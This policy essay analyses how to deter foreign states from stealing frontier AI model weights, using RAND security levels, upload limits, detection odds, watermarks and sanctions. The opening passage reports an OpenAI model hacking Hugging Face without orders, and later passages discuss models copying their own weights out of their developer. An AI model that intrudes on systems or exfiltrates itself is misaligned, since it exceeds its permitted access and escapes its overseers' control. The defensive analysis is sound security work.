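Agents create a more serious problem when they act without orders. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human instruction. Identifying the model as the intruder took several days, according to *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). In that time, investigators could have mistaken the intrusion for the work of a foreign state. As such incidents become more common, governments will be less confident that any particular intrusion had a state sponsor, because many could instead be the work of an agent acting without orders.

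AI agents also give a guilty state a new excuse. If investigators traced stolen weights to an agent run by a Chinese contractor, Beijing could say that the agent had exceeded its instructions, much as it might now blame a freelancer. Washington could answer that a state is responsible for tools it fails to control, but it would have trouble insisting on that after an American company's model broke into Hugging Face. Grassley and Banks had already asked developers what they would do if one of their models tried to copy its own weights out of the company. In that case there might be no thief to deter, unless someone then chose to keep and use the copy.

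## Deterring weight theft by making it fail or pay less

Security measures can work even when there is no one to punish. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) class an AI model that tries to copy its own weights as an insider threat, and find that the defences against it largely overlap with those against a foreign state. Against a state, denial can lower the chance that a theft succeeds or the value of a stolen copy.

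### RAND's attackers and security levels

The current vocabulary for weight security comes from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. The researchers sorted attackers into five categories by the resources behind an operation and described the security needed to stop each one. They also listed 38 ways to reach the weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Eight of these were probably feasible only for the two most capable categories, so a company that plans only for criminals may not have considered them.

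| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Basic access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Moderate-effort or untargeted attacks by professionals | Weights kept on servers, with every copy monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers of security |
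| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The most capable states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but they mount only a handful of top-priority ones. Thiergart and colleagues compare a top-priority operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

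RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### What developers promise

Few developers claim to be able to stop a determined state. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic security standard, which covered attacks by criminals, corporate spies and employees, but covered those by state-sponsored programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later, especially if AI began to speed up AI research dramatically.

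Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could automate AI research or replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation unilaterally. Its own plan for models that automate research includes "moonshot" projects to find defences against the best-resourced attackers, but it does not commit to having those defences in place.

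Among other developers, some promise to protect their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, and some have made no public security commitment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A thief who would settle for any good American model can therefore target a developer with weaker defences.

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The group doesn't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether encrypted links between distant data centres can withstand attacks by a state.

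Some developers have also tightened physical security. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has walled off parts of its offices and that Meta keeps most staff out of the building where its leading AI team works. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic said that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and warned that states might pressure its staff.

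### Making theft slower and riskier

Weight files are much larger than a model's written answers, so a developer can limit the data leaving its servers without cutting off its customers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* predicts that a leading model will send out at most a few orders of magnitude more data over its lifetime than its weights contain. A thief who hid the weights in that traffic would need a substantial share of it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a further check, intended to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. Rinberg, one of its authors, reports that Anthropic has adopted upload limits.

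Extra time helps because each day gives the developer another chance to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give the thief's chance of finishing undetected as

(1 − p)^T

where p is the chance of detection each day and T is the number of days. In the invented case, copying Aldermoor's two terabytes at 50 gigabytes a night takes forty nights. If Aldermoor has a 1.7 per cent chance of noticing each night, the thief finishes about half the time. A limit of 21 gigabytes a night would stretch the theft to 95 nights and cut the chance of success to about 20 per cent. Raising the nightly chance of detection to 4 per cent would have the same effect without any limit.

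These figures may be too optimistic. Brown and colleagues find that a thief may need to move much less data than the size of the file suggests. If a tenth were enough, the theft would take less than ten nights even with the limit, and would succeed about 85 per cent of the time. Some of RAND's experts also considered limits on output extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

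Keeping fewer copies of the weights gives the developer fewer places to watch, and a strong defence around one copy doesn't help if a researcher has another on a laptop. Strict access rules also make it harder for an insider to steal the weights. If two people must approve any sensitive operation on them, a foreign service may have to recruit or deceive both, and either might report the approach. Some of RAND's experts wanted the number of people with access reduced to the low tens, but others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

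### Making a stolen copy less useful

Developers could make stolen weights useless by keeping them encrypted except inside approved chips. Current chips are not secure enough for this. Thiergart and colleagues note that some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor, and that chipmakers' designs do not cover physical attacks. Gekker and colleagues call protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security, and propose research on hardware to enforce that protection.

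A thief who gets a usable copy of the weights still needs chips to run it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once developers publish weights, export controls work only at the right chokepoints. If weights are stolen, governments may be able to restrict the chips they run on. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. China's shortage of chips would limit a company trying to serve millions of customers more than it would limit an intelligence agency with a few hundred analysts.

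The shortage also gives China a reason to steal. A developer without enough chips to train a frontier model gains more from stealing one, because it then needs only enough chips to run it. China may also be able to evade the controls. Antena 3's *Cum face China rost de cipurile AI interzise de SUA*, relaying a New York Times report, says that the Ministry of State Security has spent at least two years helping Chinese companies obtain banned chips, partly by smuggling. The ministry could therefore help a company get both the model and the chips to run it.

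A stolen copy also loses value as newer models appear. 80,000 Hours puts China's best models about six and a half months behind American ones. If a copy lost all its value at a steady rate over that period, stretching the theft from 40 nights to 95 would remove a further 28 per cent of the original value. But a thief that used the model to speed up its own AI research might keep much of the benefit after the model was out of date. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from such internal research.

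Exclusion from foreign markets makes a stolen copy worth less to a company that wants to sell it. A fingerprint or watermark can help, because governments and cloud providers can refuse a matching product without knowing who stole the weights. Brown and colleagues found forensic watermarks cheap and reasonably robust. Suppose a copy is worth 100 units to a company, including 30 from foreign sales, and examiners recognise the model 80 per cent of the time. Exclusion would then reduce the copy's expected value to 76 units. A military laboratory that used the model in secret would lose nothing, because it would have no foreign sales and give examiners nothing to test.

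### How much punishment would match better security

Suppose stolen weights are worth 100 units to a state and a theft has a 50 per cent chance of success. The state expects to gain 50. Security that cuts the chance to 20 per cent reduces the expected gain by 30, to 20. Punishment would have to impose an expected penalty of 30 to have the same effect.

| Chance of detecting the attempt and identifying the state | Chance of punishment after that | Penalty needed |
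|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 600 |
| 50% | 20% | 300 |
| 100% | 20% | 150 |
| 50% | 50% | 120 |
| 75% | 50% | 80 |

At the odds in the second row, sanctions that cost the state 100 would deter theft only a third as much as the better security. Even with perfect attribution, they would deter it less than the better security if Washington imposed them only one time in five.

Either approach leaves the state expecting to gain 20, so it would still go ahead unless the operation cost more than that. Together they do better. If the chance of punishment is 10 per cent, as in the second row, and the developer has already cut the chance of success to 20 per cent, a penalty above 200 would deter the state. Without the better security, the penalty would have to exceed 500.

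Security also limits the damage when deterrence fails. If it cuts each attempt's chance of success from 50 to 20 per cent, a state that makes ten attempts can expect two to succeed instead of five. But the state needs only one success, and even at 20 per cent, five independent attempts give it a 67 per cent chance of at least one. The developer therefore has to learn from each failed attempt and close the route the thief used.

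### Imperfect security and slower research

Security can deter theft without being perfect. The strongest reason to doubt deterrence by denial is that no developer may ever be able to keep out a state that makes its weights a top priority. But a developer that reached SL4 and stopped all standard state operations would force a foreign service to use one of its few top-priority operations, which it could otherwise have aimed at a military target. The service might well do that for the most valuable models, so SL4 would probably deter more thefts of ordinary frontier models than of one that could automate research.

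Thieves may also switch to something easier to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a person can pass on some technical know-how in a brief conversation. Companies can also distil a model, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say distillation has considerably shortened Chinese developers' work. Protecting the weights is still worthwhile, because neither route gives the thief the finished model.

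A more practical problem is that tight security hinders research. Under the draft SL5 standard, each isolated area holding weights must be in a single building, and staff must test and sign all code before running it there. Staff would have to move large amounts of data between these areas on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it impossible to train one model across distant data centres.

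A developer that accepts these costs alone may fall behind its competitors. Anthropic gives this as a reason for not committing to its industry-wide recommendations. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the earlier policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a model dangerous enough to trigger expensive safeguards.

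Whether the added security is worth the slowdown depends on how likely an attempted theft is. Suppose a theft would wipe out the whole American lead of six and a half months. If an attempt is certain, security that cuts its chance of success by 30 percentage points saves about two months of the lead on average. That is more than the 1.2 months lost if the security slows research by 10 per cent for a year. If the chance of an attempt is only 50 per cent, the expected saving falls to about one month, slightly less than the time lost. Requiring the same security of all American developers would prevent it from putting some at a disadvantage to others, but they would still slow down relative to China.

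### When better security also identifies the thief

Monitoring can support both denial and punishment. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for intruders and suspicious insiders. These logs could help stop a theft in progress and later help investigators identify the thief. Aldermoor's fourteen days of traffic records would have been little use against a theft that lasted 95 nights.

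Suppose monitoring cuts the chance of success to 20 per cent and raises the chance of attribution from 50 to 75 per cent. With a penalty of 100 and a one in five chance that attribution leads to punishment, the expected penalty rises from 10 to 15. The state's expected net gain falls from 40 to 5, so even a modest operating cost could deter it.

Better security preserves the threat of punishment only if investigators can identify the state behind a failed attempt and the government is willing to punish such attempts. Matching a model's fingerprint to the stolen weights is possible only after a theft succeeds. If such matches were the only evidence, better security would reduce the expected penalty along with the expected gain, because fewer thefts would succeed. Some security measures also reveal little about the attacker. For example, a limit on outgoing data may stop a theft without showing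 who attempted it.

Strong network security may also make punishment easier. If hackers cannot reach the weights from abroad, a foreign service has to rely more on company insiders, whom the police can arrest. Linwei Ding stood trial in the United States, unlike the Chinese army officers whom prosecutors charged in 2014. But an arrest may not show whether the insider was working for a foreign service, as in the case of the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder.
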